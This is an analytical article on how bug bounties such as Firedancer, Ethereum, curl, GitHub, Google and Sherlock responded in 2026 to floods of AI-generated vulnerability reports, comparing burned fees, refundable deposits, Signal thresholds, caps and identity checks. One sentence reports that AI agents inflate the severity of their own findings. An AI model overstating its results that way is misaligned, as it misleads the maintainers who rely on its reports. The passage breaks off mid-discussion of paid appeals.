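Jump introduced its fee in October 2026. According to the Taipei journalist 吳 (2026), in *AI垃圾訊息攪局 Jump Crypto對Firedancer漏洞報告開徵1 SOL提報費*, each report on Firedancer now costs 1 SOL, a unit of Solana's currency then worth about $100. Jump burns the fee even if the report is invalid, out of scope or a duplicate. A new submission platform also limits reports to 3,000 characters, roughly 500 English words.

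At the same time, Jump doubled its rewards for qualifying bugs until 20 November and tripled them for bugs related to Alpenglow, Solana's new voting system. A critical Alpenglow bug could earn up to $300,000. Ishan Bhatt, a researcher at Jump, explained that AI had made bugs easy to find, but judging reports still took a lot of work.

Jump had learned this from a contest with a $1 million prize pool and no such fee, which ran from 9 April to 9 May 2026. According to 吳, 162 researchers sent 809 reports, which identified 127 distinct security issues. Nearly half of the valid reports were duplicates. The queue of unprocessed reports peaked at 299, and Jump's engineers spent so long on invalid reports that they fixed important bugs late.

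These figures imply roughly 230 to 250 valid reports, counting duplicates, or a validity rate of about 30%, which is in the middle of the range that HackerOne's figures imply for bug bounties in general. The contest's reports were therefore not unusually bad on average, but 27 arrived each day, and the longest queue held about 11 days' worth.

The contest already had most of the usual filters. Immunefi, the bounty platform that hosted it, required participants to prove their identity and supply a runnable proof of concept, according to its contest page, *Audit Comp* (2026). Reports that showed only that an attacker could reach a piece of code did not qualify. Immunefi triaged the reports and promised a reply within 48 hours on weekdays. About 70% of reports were still invalid. This is the best evidence that a proof-of-concept rule doesn't prevent a flood of invalid reports by itself, and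 it makes Jump's decision to try a fee easier to understand.

The contest also had features that would attract many participants under any rules. Firedancer had 636,000 lines of code and no completed audit, so there were plenty of bugs to find, and the large prize pool had a deadline.

### What a $100 fee deters

For a $300,000 reward, a $100 fee and a report that costs $1 to write, the break-even chance is about 1 in 3,000. For comparison, the table applies the same $100 fee to Ethereum's maximum rewards, although Ethereum's actual burn may be smaller or larger.

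| Maximum reward | Break-even chance with a $100 fee | Fee that would make it 2% |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 (Ethereum, critical) | 0.01% | $19,999 |
| $300,000 (Firedancer, critical Alpenglow bug) | 0.03% | $5,999 |
| $50,000 (Ethereum, high) | 0.20% | $999 |
| $10,000 (Ethereum, medium) | 1.0% | $199 |
| $2,000 (Ethereum, low) | 5.1% | $39 |

With the fee, a report needs about a hundred times the chance of winning to be worth sending. Without it, a report that costs a dollar to produce would be worth sending for a 1 in 300,000 chance of the Alpenglow prize. But sending reports that are wrong 999 times in 1,000 still makes money on average. Jump also weakened the fee's effect by tripling the reward, since the same fee against a $100,000 prize would require a chance of about 1 in 1,000.

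In practice the fee probably deters more people than this, because few can afford to keep paying for a small chance of a large reward. Suppose someone pays $10,100 to send 100 reports, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $300,000. The expected winnings are $30,000, but there is a 90% chance of winning nothing. A student with a laptop and an AI subscription is unlikely to try it. A well-funded company might, and it could also afford the best tools for checking its reports first. The fee therefore selects partly by wealth, and it is hard to say how closely wealth is related to report quality.

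One flat fee can't suit both large and small rewards. To exclude reports with less than a 2% chance of winning the Alpenglow prize, Jump would have to charge about $6,000, and hardly any individual would pay that to report a minor bug. A developer could instead base the fee on the severity the researcher claims, and cap the reward at that level. Somebody who called a minor bug critical would then pay the higher fee. This would address a weakness of AI-written reports, since Baxevanis finds that agents inflate severity to match the drama of their own write-ups. However, an honest researcher who underestimated a bug's severity would lose most of the reward, and severity is often the hardest part of a report to judge.

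Exchange rates also matter because Jump set its fee in SOL, while the rewards are in dollars. If the price of SOL doubled and Jump changed nothing, submitters would need nearly twice the chance of a reward to break even.

**Duplicates.** A researcher can reduce the risk of an invalid report by checking her work, but she can't see what others have submitted. If the burn is again $100 and half of all valid reports are duplicates, as nearly half were in the contest, a researcher who is always right still pays an average of $200 in fees for each reward. That amount is trivial beside a $300,000 prize, but it is a tenth of Ethereum's maximum for a low-severity fault. Charging for duplicates is defensible because they take time to read and make up much of the volume, though the fee falls on people who did good work but were slow.

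The developer can create duplicates as well. The Foundation's agents check each candidate against a running list of faults the team already knows about, has fixed or has rejected. If the agents find a fault first and the maintainers have not yet published a fix, an outsider who reports it loses her burn and may have no way to confirm that the Foundation knew. Under the terms of Jump's earlier standing bounty, Immunefi prohibited Firedancer from calling a report known or duplicate without clear and verifiable evidence. Such a rule matters more once researchers pay to submit, but Ethereum's published rules contain nothing similar.

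### Reporting a fault without wanting a reward

Someone who seeks no reward mainly needs to know whether they must pay the fee to have a report considered at all, or only to be eligible for a reward.

Ethereum's rules come close to the second. The Ethereum Foundation requires all vulnerability reports to go through the form, which requires a burn. In 2025, the bounty page also accepted reports by email for free. The Foundation still listed a security email address in May 2026, when a public directory of bug bounties copied its security contacts, so a free message could probably reach someone. But the same list refers researchers to the bounty's rules, and the Foundation has not promised to consider emailed reports.

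A researcher could also report the fault directly to the team that maintains the affected client. She would give up the bounty, because the Foundation does not pay for faults that a researcher has reported to other parties without its agreement. This is a reasonable way to avoid the fee for someone who wants the fault fixed and doesn't care about money. It is possible because independent teams write Ethereum's clients, and it would not be possible if one company both wrote the software and ran the bounty.

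Some people pay the burn with no chance of a cash reward. The Foundation accepts anonymous and pseudonymous reports, but it pays only people who prove their identity, and it can't pay anyone in a country under sanctions. An anonymous researcher can have the reward sent to a charity or collect points on a public leaderboard. These researchers may still report a serious fault out of concern for the network, but they must now pay to do so. Another free option is to publish the details immediately, which would warn attackers as well as users.

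It is less clear what free ways to report Firedancer bugs remain. 吳 mentions no exemption for people who decline a reward. Jump also had a standing bounty on Immunefi for an earlier hybrid client, which combined parts of Firedancer with another team's software. As of June 2026, Immunefi listed rewards from $5,000 for a low-severity bug to $500,000 for a critical one. During the contest, Jump told researchers to report bugs in the hybrid's own code there, but it may not have kept that option open after introducing the fee.

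Neither project seems to have a rule that waives the fee for researchers with a good record or for those who give up any claim to a reward. The second kind of waiver would do little harm, because people gambling on a prize have no reason to submit a report that can't earn money, though people who want public credit still might.

### Cohen's refundable deposit

Bram Cohen's 2026 proposal is much gentler than either burn, because submitters post a deposit and get it back if they are earnest. He thinks even $100 would probably make a huge difference. Cohen's company has spent a lot of engineering time on bad reports. Bounty platforms filter out many of them but have to forward any that are outside their expertise, so the hardest reports to judge still reach the company.

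He does not object to using AI to find bugs. He suspects that even the people who send mostly bogus reports have done serious work, training models to find bugs and filtering the results, and that they keep submitting because some reports succeed. If he is right, a deposit could work well on them, because they already have a filter and would only need to make it stricter. But under his generous refund rule, they might be judged earnest and get most of their deposits back, which would leave them little reason to change.

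Honest researchers fare considerably better with a deposit than with a burned fee. Participants in the Firedancer contest sent an average of five reports each. At $100 a report, a researcher who sent five in good faith, one of them valid and new, would have lost $500 if the fee were burned. Under Cohen's plan, she would have recovered the full $500 once the reviewers finished.

Cohen expected his suggestion to upset people, because it violates the traditional ethos of bug bounties. He made it publicly so that others who wanted a deposit could blame him for the idea. One reader who replied had seen the problem in a security competition run by CircuitDAO, where judges went through hundreds of reports and accepted only a few issues. The reader thought that proofs of concept help but make valid reports more work to write, and that a reviewer who skims an AI-written report will probably skim an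 AI-written proof of concept too.

That reader preferred a rule used by Sherlock, a company that runs security contests. Sherlock pays researchers only if they have at least two valid findings and more than 20% of their submissions are valid. This penalises researchers who send many careless reports, without requiring anyone to pay. It would also deny payment to a newcomer who sent a single excellent report.

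Published objections to the two burns are harder to find, and 吳 quotes nobody outside Jump. Judging by the rules, the most likely complaints are that researchers pay for a decision the developer makes alone, that they pay even if someone else reported the bug first, and that nobody compensates them if the decision is wrong.

### Burning the money or keeping it

Cohen also worries that scammers could set up fake bounties to collect submitters' money. At $100 per report, a fake bounty that attracted as many reports as the Firedancer contest (809) would bring in $80,900. AI probably makes this scam easier, since a model can write a fake project as easily as a fake report. Making the deposits refundable wouldn't protect submitters, because the scammer would decide who gets a refund.

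Burning removes this source of income. On a public blockchain, the researcher can also check that the money went to an address from which nobody can recover it, so she doesn't have to trust the project. A promise to give the money to charity requires more trust, since she would have to confirm that the charity exists and received the money.

This protection is most useful when researchers don't know the developer. The Ethereum Foundation and Jump both have reputations worth far more than a few tens of thousands of dollars, so they would have little reason to run a scheme to collect fees. They might have been able to keep the money without alarming many people.

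The fees could also have helped pay for review. If Jump's reviewers worked at the pace of Elastic's engineers, the contest's 809 reports would take between 405 and 809 hours to review. At $100 an hour, this would cost between $40,000 and $81,000, which a $100 fee per report would have covered. Blockchain faults may take longer to judge, and the real hourly cost may be higher, but a fee of this size could still pay for a good part of the triage if the developer kept it.

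Burning also doesn't reduce the developer's larger incentive to reject a valid report, which is to avoid paying the reward. An independent adjudicator, or a rule that requires the developer to produce evidence, addresses this directly.

A developer could combine the two approaches by holding a deposit during review, refunding it if the report is valid or earnest, and burning it otherwise. The developer would gain nothing from a forfeited deposit, and honest researchers would usually get their money back. However, someone would again have to decide who was earnest, leading to the argument that Cohen feared and that a fee burned in every case avoids. Neither Ethereum nor Firedancer has chosen this design.

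### Evidence since the fees began

Neither the Ethereum Foundation nor Jump appears to have published how many reports it has received since it began charging, or what share of them were valid, so outsiders cannot tell whether either fee has worked.

Ethereum provides weak evidence that its burn did not end a surge in reports. On 17 May 2026, with the burn already in place, the Ethereum Foundation warned researchers on its form to expect delays of several days because of a large increase in reports. In early October, the Foundation still asked them on its *Program Bug Bounty* page to allow up to a week, and blamed AI submissions. It might have removed these notices if the surge had ended, but it may also have just left old text in place, and the delays could have been longer without the burn.

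A comparison of reports before and after Ethereum's burn would be hard to interpret, even with complete figures. MEXC reported that the Foundation quadrupled its top reward to $1 million in March 2026, around the time the burn began. AI models improved over the same months, and the Foundation's own agents were removing bugs that outsiders might have found.

Special rewards for Glamsterdam, a coming upgrade to Ethereum, create another difficulty. The maximum reward depends on when a researcher submits a report. The Ethereum Foundation pays half the usual maximum from the announcement of the release candidates until the upgrade reaches the first test network, Sepolia. Shortly after that it pays double, and after the upgrade reaches a second test network it pays one and a half times the usual maximum. A low-severity Glamsterdam bug earns nothing in the first period but up to $4,000 in the second,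 so a researcher who finds one early has a reason to wait, despite the risk that someone else reports it first. Reports would therefore cluster after the Sepolia upgrade for reasons unrelated to the burn.

Jump's contest gives a better baseline than anything available for Ethereum, but it was a one-month competition, whereas the fee applies to a continuing bounty. Reports would probably have fallen after the contest under any rules, because the deadline had passed and researchers had already identified 127 issues. Jump also introduced the fee, the character limit and temporarily higher rewards together. If reports become fewer and better, the fee could be the cause, or the higher rewards may have drawn stronger researchers. Those rewards ended on 20 November, so the fee has operated at standard rewards for only about two weeks.

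Ethereum's transactions are public, so outsiders who knew the details of the burn transaction could probably count how many people had paid. That count would not show how many reports were valid or how many researchers had stayed away. Jump could find out more by waiving the fee for a randomly chosen half of new researchers and comparing how many valid, distinct bugs each group reported. Some people would open extra accounts to try to avoid the fee, but the contest's identity check would catch most of them.

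## Bug bounties that chose other filters: curl, GitHub and Google

Most bug bounties swamped by AI-written reports in 2026 did not start charging for submissions. Some cut or removed their rewards, some restricted who could submit or how many reports each person could send, and Google stopped accepting one kind of report. A deposit is worth collecting only if it works better than these alternatives or excludes fewer people.

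### The size of the flood

HackerOne received 46,947 reports in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier (Rice, 2026, *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*). About 25% were valid, a share that had held steady as volume grew. Companies therefore learned of many more real faults, but invalid reports also rose, from roughly 20,000 a month to 35,000. In the third quarter, volume was 130% higher than a year before (Lee, 2026, *Navigating the AI Wave*).

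Other recipients saw steeper rises. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and that most were false positives or poor AI-generated findings. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) says that its own submissions have grown 453% since October 2025. About 66% of its reporters said they had used AI, up from 16% when Wordfence began tracking AI use. Reporters had little reason to lie, because Wordfence pays them the same whether or not they use AI.

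HackerOne's validity rate was even lower a decade earlier. By 2015, according to HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation*, 19% of reports on the platform were valid on average, and Facebook's security team was reading more than 20 invalid reports for each valid one. Facebook could hire people to do this, but a small open-source project with the same mix of reports has to take the time from work on its software.

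### Why curl dropped its reward instead of charging

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data. Stenberg, in *The pressure*, puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion. The project opened its bounty in 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. For years more than 15% of reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the rate fell below 5%.

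Three or four of the seven people on curl's security team review each report, and each spends between half an hour and three hours on it (Stenberg 2025, *Death by a thousand slops*). At a 5% validity rate, the team therefore spent between 30 and 240 person-hours for each real vulnerability it found. Some team members had only about three hours a week for curl.

Stenberg closed the bounty at the end of January 2026. AI slop was one reason, but he also thought that human reporters were doing worse than before, and that many argued at length that their findings were critical but never helped fix them. HackerOne's penalties did little to stop them, because a new user who lost reputation could open another account.

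He had once said he would charge such people if he could. By January he had decided that dropping the reward was better, for three reasons:

- Taking payments from people in many countries is complicated and needs continuing upkeep.
- Refunds, complaints and chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a card payment, create more work.
- A charge would keep some people away, including some who had found real faults.

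He had also earlier called a fee a rather hostile step for a project that wants to be open to everyone, and noted that neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect one. He did not rule out charging later.

The administrative objection is strong for a project of curl's size. In the first half of 2025 curl received about two reports a week, so a $25 deposit would have brought in about $2,600 a year, most of which the project might have had to refund or argue over. A platform could spread the cost of a payment system over thousands of programmes. One of Stenberg's readers pointed out that cryptocurrency avoids banks, and Ethereum and Firedancer collect their fees this way. But people who report faults in blockchains usually own cryptocurrency already.

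Whether the third objection holds depends on the size of the charge and on who pays it. Several readers proposed $20 or $25. Another replied that people who mass-produce reports would accept the loss for a 1 in 100 chance of a payout. At curl's average reward, with a $25 deposit and a $1 writing cost, the break-even chance is about 2.2%, so those people would lose money. But reporters who were right 4% of the time, close to the 2025 average, would have made a profit. Raising the break-even chance to 5% would have taken a deposit of about $60.

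One reader suggested charging only new accounts that wanted a reward and letting everyone else report for free. Abolishing the reward also lets unpaid critics report for free, and it needs no payment system. It deters people who only want money more than any deposit would, because even a report that is certain to be valid earns nothing. It also hurts skilled researchers who live on bounties, and Stenberg accepted that curl might lose some of them.

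### Reports to curl after the bounty

Reports fell at first. On 12 February, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, noted the drop but thought it was too early to draw conclusions, and some slop was still arriving. Two weeks later, Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, wrote that the inflow had "dried out substantially". However, curl had moved from HackerOne to GitHub's reporting system on the day the bounty ended, so some people may not have found the new address. GitHub's system lacked features the team needed, such as labels for slop and a way to publish invalid reports. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without a reward.

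The reports came back too, and they were much better. In late April, Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the volume at about double the 2025 rate and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%. Each report was more than three times as likely to be real, so the team was receiving over six times as many real vulnerabilities. In May the team received 18 reports within 24 hours, which Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, compared to the number received in two months two years earlier.

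Stenberg attributes curl's shift to frequent, decent reports to changes in tooling, not to the missing reward. When somebody asked on social media what curl had changed, he answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". More than twenty other open-source projects told him they had seen the same shift.

Better tools can't fully explain the drop in slop at curl. Google still offered rewards for faults in its open-source software in September 2026, and it was receiving so many invalid automated reports that it stopped taking them. Reporters to curl had access to the same tools, yet Stenberg says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from that autumn that slop had practically disappeared since spring. Most likely, improved tools raised the quality of careful people's reports, while the lack of a reward kept many careless people away. Google is a more famous target with many more projects,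 so the comparison is only suggestive. Rewards don't always bring a flood of reports either. In 2025, curl's reports rose sharply while those to Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid, stayed roughly flat.

curl still received reports of serious flaws without offering a reward. In September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023, a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Tong was working on Anthropic's scanning service, so the case is weak evidence of whether a freelance researcher would have done the same work without a reward.

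By summer the curl team was struggling with the number of accurate reports, and it stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg knew of only one person who tried to get around the pause. He said the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though he could not yet tell whether attackers had benefited from it. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so that more volunteers can help and the private queue holds only the more severe ones. Public reporting does give attackers a slightly longer head start on the less severe vulnerabilities.

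A refundable deposit would have done little to reduce the number of accurate reports, and a fee would have reduced the workload only by deterring useful reports along with the rest.

In November, at its own request, the curl project received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from Anthropic's scanner. The team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, found that three were not bugs, and judged one to be completely wrong. If Anthropic had put a $100 deposit on each claim, it would have forfeited $4,000 if refunds required a confirmed vulnerability, but only $400 if any real problem qualified. The team had also begun to set a higher bar for low-severity vulnerabilities, so some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Under a standard like this, whether submitters get their deposits back depends partly on where the adjudicator sets the bar at the time.

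### GitHub's two tiers

GitHub, which hosts software projects for more than 180 million developers, kept its bounty but made it harder to enter. It first announced stricter standards for reports. Researchers would need a working proof of concept that showed real harm, and would have to check any AI tool's output before submitting it. Minor findings that led to a fix would earn branded merchandise instead of cash.

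The larger change took effect on 27 July 2026, when GitHub created a permanent invited tier with higher rewards and faster replies, and replaced the public tier's reward ranges with fixed sums.

| Severity | Public reward | Invited reward | Findings needed for an invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | Seven |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | Four |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | Two |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | One |

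GitHub cut its public rewards by at least half at every severity level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). The cut alone would do little to discourage people from submitting reports that are unlikely to earn a reward. If a report costs $1 to write, lowering the reward from $20,000 to $10,000 raises the chance of success needed to break even from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000.

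Newcomers pay for entry through lower rewards. Someone who qualifies with seven low-severity findings receives $1,750, where an invited researcher would have received $7,000 for the same work. Someone who qualifies with two high-severity findings receives $10,000 instead of $40,000. In both cases the difference is larger than any deposit that Stenberg's readers proposed. But researchers give up this money only if they succeed, and they never have to find money in advance, so the arrangement is much easier on a skilled but poor researcher than a fee would be.

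### How a Signal score works

GitHub's public tier also requires a minimum Signal, HackerOne's measure of how often a researcher's reports are valid. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* defines Signal as the average number of reputation points a researcher has gained or lost per report, on a scale from −10 to 7. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a researcher gains 7 points for a valid report, loses 5 for one that a company closes as "not applicable" and loses 10 for spam. Duplicates and reports closed as "informative" don't count towards Signal.

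Each company chooses its own threshold, and HackerOne compares it with the researcher's score over the past 365 days. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* describes 0.0 as the long-standing default for most programmes. GitHub's announcement doesn't give its threshold. The Node.js project, which maintains a widely used system for running JavaScript, chose 1.0 after it received over 30 reports in a month, according to its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026).

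If v is the share of counted reports that are valid and the rest are "not applicable", Signal is 7v − 5(1 − v), or 12v − 5. The Signal thresholds then correspond to the following values of v.

| Minimum Signal | Share of counted reports that must be valid |
|---|---|
| −1.0 | 33% |
| 0.0 | 42% |
| 1.0 | 50% |
| 3.0 | 67% |

A Signal of 1.0 therefore requires roughly the same accuracy as a deposit of almost $5,000 would for a $5,000 reward. No bounty could charge that much. A score can be so much stricter because it is based on a year of reports, whereas a deposit has to deter each report separately.

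The "informative" category softens the rule in much the same way as Cohen's refunds for earnest mistakes, but the company decides when to apply it. A researcher with five valid reports and five "not applicable" ones has a Signal of 1.0. If a company had wrongly marked one of the valid reports "not applicable", her Signal would be −0.2, below the default threshold at every other company that uses it. Under a deposit, the same error would cost her $100 and the reward, but no other company would hear of it.

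Signal also ignores severity. On average, a report with a 90% chance of proving a trivial fault earns 5.8 points, while one with a 30% chance of proving a critical fault loses 1.4. A company might gladly spend an hour checking the second report, but a researcher protecting her score has a reason not to submit it. GitHub's invited tier partly corrects for this, since one critical finding is enough to qualify.

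### Newcomers and the trial reports

HackerOne lets researchers who don't meet a programme's threshold send a few trial reports. GitHub announced that newcomers would get up to four, but HackerOne's current rules allow three, shared across all programmes whose thresholds the researcher doesn't meet. One valid report restores all three. A duplicate of someone else's valid report restores one if the original wasn't yet public. A researcher who uses all three without success has to wait 90 days.

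Intigriti's *Common AI misconceptions debugged* says that new researchers have historically been right about 15% of the time. If each report is an independent attempt, such a newcomer has a 39% chance of at least one success in three reports, so about six in ten will have to wait. Over four batches of three in nine months, that chance rises to 86%. A newcomer who is right half the time has an 88% chance of succeeding within the first three reports. The trial reports therefore admit good researchers quickly and average ones slowly, and they require only time.

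They also let an independent critic report a single fault, even if she never reports another, as long as she hasn't used up her trial reports elsewhere.

Node.js initially let people without a score report through HackerOne, but on 19 February 2026 it closed that route and told new researchers to contact its security staff on Slack. Someone with a good finding can still explain it to a person there, but she has to be willing to approach a stranger, and the project has made no promise about how it will treat such messages.

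### What earlier research suggests about accuracy rules

Security economists studied these rules long before the flood of reports. In *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (2016), Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags modelled a researcher who chooses how much effort to spend on checking reports. They compared existing incentives for checking and proposed a scheme that would let each researcher check as much as suited them. They later modelled the accuracy thresholds and limits on reporting rates that platforms had begun to use.

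Filters are hard to design because testing a finding costs some researchers more than others. Suppose one researcher can test a finding for $10 and another needs $200 of computing time because she works on unusual systems. Under a single accuracy threshold, both must meet the same standard, and the second may stop reporting even if nobody else looks at those systems. A deposit is more flexible because each researcher can decide whether checking costs more than the money she risks. A cap on the number of reports encourages checking only if a researcher has more findings than she can submit, since she then has a reason to send the best ones.

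*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023) gives some idea of what might drive researchers away. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 bug hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the answers, and interviewed 24. Respondents rated money and the chance to learn as the most important benefits, and reputation as one of the least. The worst difficulties were disputes and poor communication, such as companies not responding.

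These answers predate the flood, but they are relevant to each of the choices above. curl removed one of the two things hunters value most. Few hunters seem to care about the Signal score as an honour, so it probably works because it controls access to paid programmes. A deposit would give hunters and companies something else to dispute.

### Google's freeze and Apple's quota

Google started a bug bounty for its open-source software in 2022, covering projects such as the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting new reports of product vulnerabilities, meaning faults in the software itself. Google said that automated submissions were increasing and that the vast majority of them were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

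A freeze excludes researchers regardless of their record, and they can do nothing to earn a way back. In that respect it is harsher than any fee. Google's bounty for its cloud services may still take reports about certain projects, and its Patch Rewards Program pays people who improve the security of its open-source code. Paying for patches is also a filter, since researchers have to produce something useful before anyone reviews it. But a language model can write a patch too, and someone has to check that it works.

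Google hasn't published figures on what the freeze achieved, and it can't directly count the real bugs that researchers then reported elsewhere, kept to themselves or sold.

Apple set a milder limit in August 2026, capping the number of reports a researcher may have open. The cap raised concerns that credible reports would be delayed (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). Bugcrowd applies a similar limit only to accounts with a poor record.

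A cap on open reports restricts researchers more when the company is slow to judge them. If a company allows five open reports and takes ten days to judge each, a researcher can send about 180 a year. If it takes 60 days, she can send about 30. A researcher with 20 real findings has to hold back 15 of them while attackers may be looking for the same faults. However, caps apply equally to rich and poor researchers, and they don't affect someone with a single fault to report.

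### Identity checks

Bugcrowd found that some submitters rotated accounts to escape penalties and others seemed to be using its verdicts to train AI systems. The second group benefits even from a rejection, so cutting the reward wouldn't necessarily stop them. Bugcrowd now bans accounts for farming submissions or for sending ten or more invalid reports, and in May 2026 it began requiring proof of identity for its managed bounties. HackerOne followed between July and September.

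These checks weaken the case for deposits. Once each person can have only one account, a banned researcher loses all future earnings on the platform. For a regular researcher, those earnings are worth far more than $100, but someone who planned to submit speculative reports for a month and leave would lose very little.

Some people can't pass the check. According to HackerOne's *ID Verification*, researchers must be at least 18 and hold a physical document that its contractor supports. HackerOne makes no exceptions for other documents, though it will discuss alternatives with people under 18. A researcher whose country's documents aren't supported can't earn a place, however good her findings are. Researchers who need to stay anonymous have to trust HackerOne with their names, though it doesn't pass their verification status to the companies.

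Both platforms exempt programmes that take reports without paying for them, a waiver that neither Ethereum nor Firedancer seems to offer. An unpaid critic can therefore usually report through an exempt programme, unless the company runs only a paid bounty.

HackerOne says its ratio of valid to invalid reports improved during this period. It also raised Signal thresholds, rewrote its code of conduct, added staff and began closing reports automatically, so the improvement can't be credited to identity checks alone. Bugcrowd has given no figures for the effect of identity checks.

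### Proof, vouching and automated triage

GitHub requires a working proof of concept, which would once have stopped most careless reporters. Stenberg remembers when writing one was a really complicated part of a researcher's job, whereas it now takes "a prompt or two". The Firedancer contest showed that such a requirement no longer keeps out most invalid reports, but it is still useful because a reviewer can run a demonstration faster than she can follow a long argument. The requirement excludes people who notice a fault but can't program, unless they can get an AI model to write the demonstration.

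Some of Stenberg's readers preferred a system in which established researchers vouch for newcomers. One wanted the project to stop trusting people who vouched for bad reporters, so that they would be careful about whom they recommended. This resembles a bond posted in reputation instead of money. It would suit someone with colleagues in the field, but a stranger with a good finding might have to spend months getting to know people before she could report it. No bug bounty appears to have published results from such a scheme.

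Automated triage is the only one of these filters that aims to reduce the work of reading reports without deterring anyone. According to Lee, HackerOne's AI agents now process close to half of all reports, closing clear cases of spam, duplicates and reports that don't apply. HackerOne says they are at least as accurate as its human analysts on these simple verdicts. In October 2026 the platform moved about 2.4 times as many reports through triage as a year earlier, roughly matching the growth in volume, and validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. It also hired more analysts, so these results aren't due to the agents alone. CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026) says that HackenProof, a bounty platform for blockchain projects, handles 70% of submissions without a person and aims to reach 85% by the end of the year.

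An agent can wrongly reject a report. On HackerOne, a researcher who comments on an automatic closure gets a free human review. This protects honest researchers, but people who mass-produce reports can automate the comments too.

One of Stenberg's readers had proposed charging for appeals. AI would judge every report for free, and a submitter who disagreed would pay a small fee for a human review. Suppose the agent wrongly rejects one valid report in 20 and an appeal requires a $25 deposit. An honest researcher would risk $25 on one valid report in 20 instead of on every report. She would get it back if the human reviewer agreed with her, and the project would handle far fewer payments than if it charged everyone at the start.

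## Contests in which entrants stake money on their own claims

Sherlock, a security company, for years let researchers enter its audit contests for free but charged for appeals. Numerai, a hedge fund, accepts stock market predictions from anyone but pays only people who stake money on theirs. In both cases, people show how confident they are in their work by risking money on it, and those who aren't confident enough to do so can still take part.

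### How a Sherlock contest worked

In an audit contest, a company about to release blockchain software opened its code to many researchers, who competed for shares of a prize pool. Each contest ran for a fixed period, from about three days for 500 lines of code to 38 days for 6,000. Only medium- and high-severity findings counted, which roughly meant faults that could lose somebody money or stop the software from doing its main job.

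A high-severity finding was worth five points and a medium-severity one was worth one point if only one researcher reported it. If n researchers reported it, each received that value multiplied by 0.9^(n−1)/n. Sherlock chose this formula to discourage people from submitting the same finding from several accounts, but it only partly works. A researcher who is alone in reporting a medium-severity finding would reduce her total from 1 point to 0.9 by submitting it again from a second account. If one rival has also reported it, the second account would raise her total from 0.45 to 0.54.

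After the deadline, researchers with a good enough record voted on each finding in return for a share of about 8% of the prize pool. The weight of each vote depended on the researcher's "signal", a score for accurate judging that is unrelated to HackerOne's Signal. A lead judge then settled the disputed cases, typically 1–10% of the total, and announced preliminary results. Entrants had 24 hours to appeal.

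Sherlock seems to have since retired these contests. In August 2026 it launched Audit Engine, in which AI systems and human researchers review the same code and an AI system judges their findings. The company said then that contests would continue alongside the new service, but by October it had listed its contest rules as deprecated and replaced by Audit Engine. Audit Engine measures what share of each participant's submissions are valid, but there is no mention of a stake in the launch announcement.

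### The record an entrant needed to be paid

Until about July 2023, Sherlock charged entrants a penalty for invalid findings in USDC, a cryptocurrency worth about a dollar. In an early draft, *Potential judging setup*, Sherlock also considered requiring every competitor to deposit 20 USDC in each contest, so that they would have something to lose.

Sherlock's *Meeting the Payout Criteria* replaced the penalty with two conditions. An entrant needed at least two valid findings, and at least 20% of her submissions since July 2023 had to be valid. Sherlock withheld her winnings until she met both conditions, then paid them in full. A newcomer with one excellent finding therefore needed a second valid finding to collect her reward.

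Suppose an entrant has 3 valid findings out of 12, and her next six are all invalid.

| Record | Valid share | Winnings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 12 | 25% | Paid |
| 3 of 15 | 20% | Paid |
| 3 of 18 | 16.7% | Withheld |
| 4 of 19 | 21.1% | Paid, including anything withheld |

The six bad reports may cost her nothing. If Sherlock had already paid her for the first three findings, it would have no winnings to withhold until she made another valid finding, and that finding alone would bring her share back above 20%. Sherlock could withhold her winnings only if she submitted the fourth valid finding with at least two more invalid ones, for a record of 4 out of 21 or worse.

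Under the 20% rule, each valid finding allows four invalid ones, so a researcher with 50 valid findings out of 100 could send another 150 invalid reports and still be paid. If each report required a deposit, the researcher would risk losing money on every one of those 150, however good their record. The 20% rule mainly affects people who are nearly always wrong. It is much more lenient than HackerOne's usual threshold, which requires about 42% of counted reports to be valid.

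Sherlock added the two-finding condition because people could otherwise open many accounts, submit one report from each and hope that a few were paid. The condition makes this harder, because someone whose reports are valid 5% of the time has only a 0.25% chance that an account's first two reports are both valid.

There is little evidence on how well the rules worked. When Sherlock introduced the new conditions, it said it was receiving hundreds of invalid findings in every contest, which suggests that the earlier penalty had not solved the problem, though it may just have been too small. Sherlock doesn't appear to have published the number of invalid findings or appeals before and after each change. It published the judging of many contests on GitHub, so an outsider could count the invalid findings and appeals, but would have to allow for differences in the code, the prizes and the number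 of entrants.

### Paying to appeal

In early 2023, an entrant who appealed in a Sherlock contest chose how much USDC to stake. If the appeal failed, Sherlock deducted that amount from the entrant's next payout.

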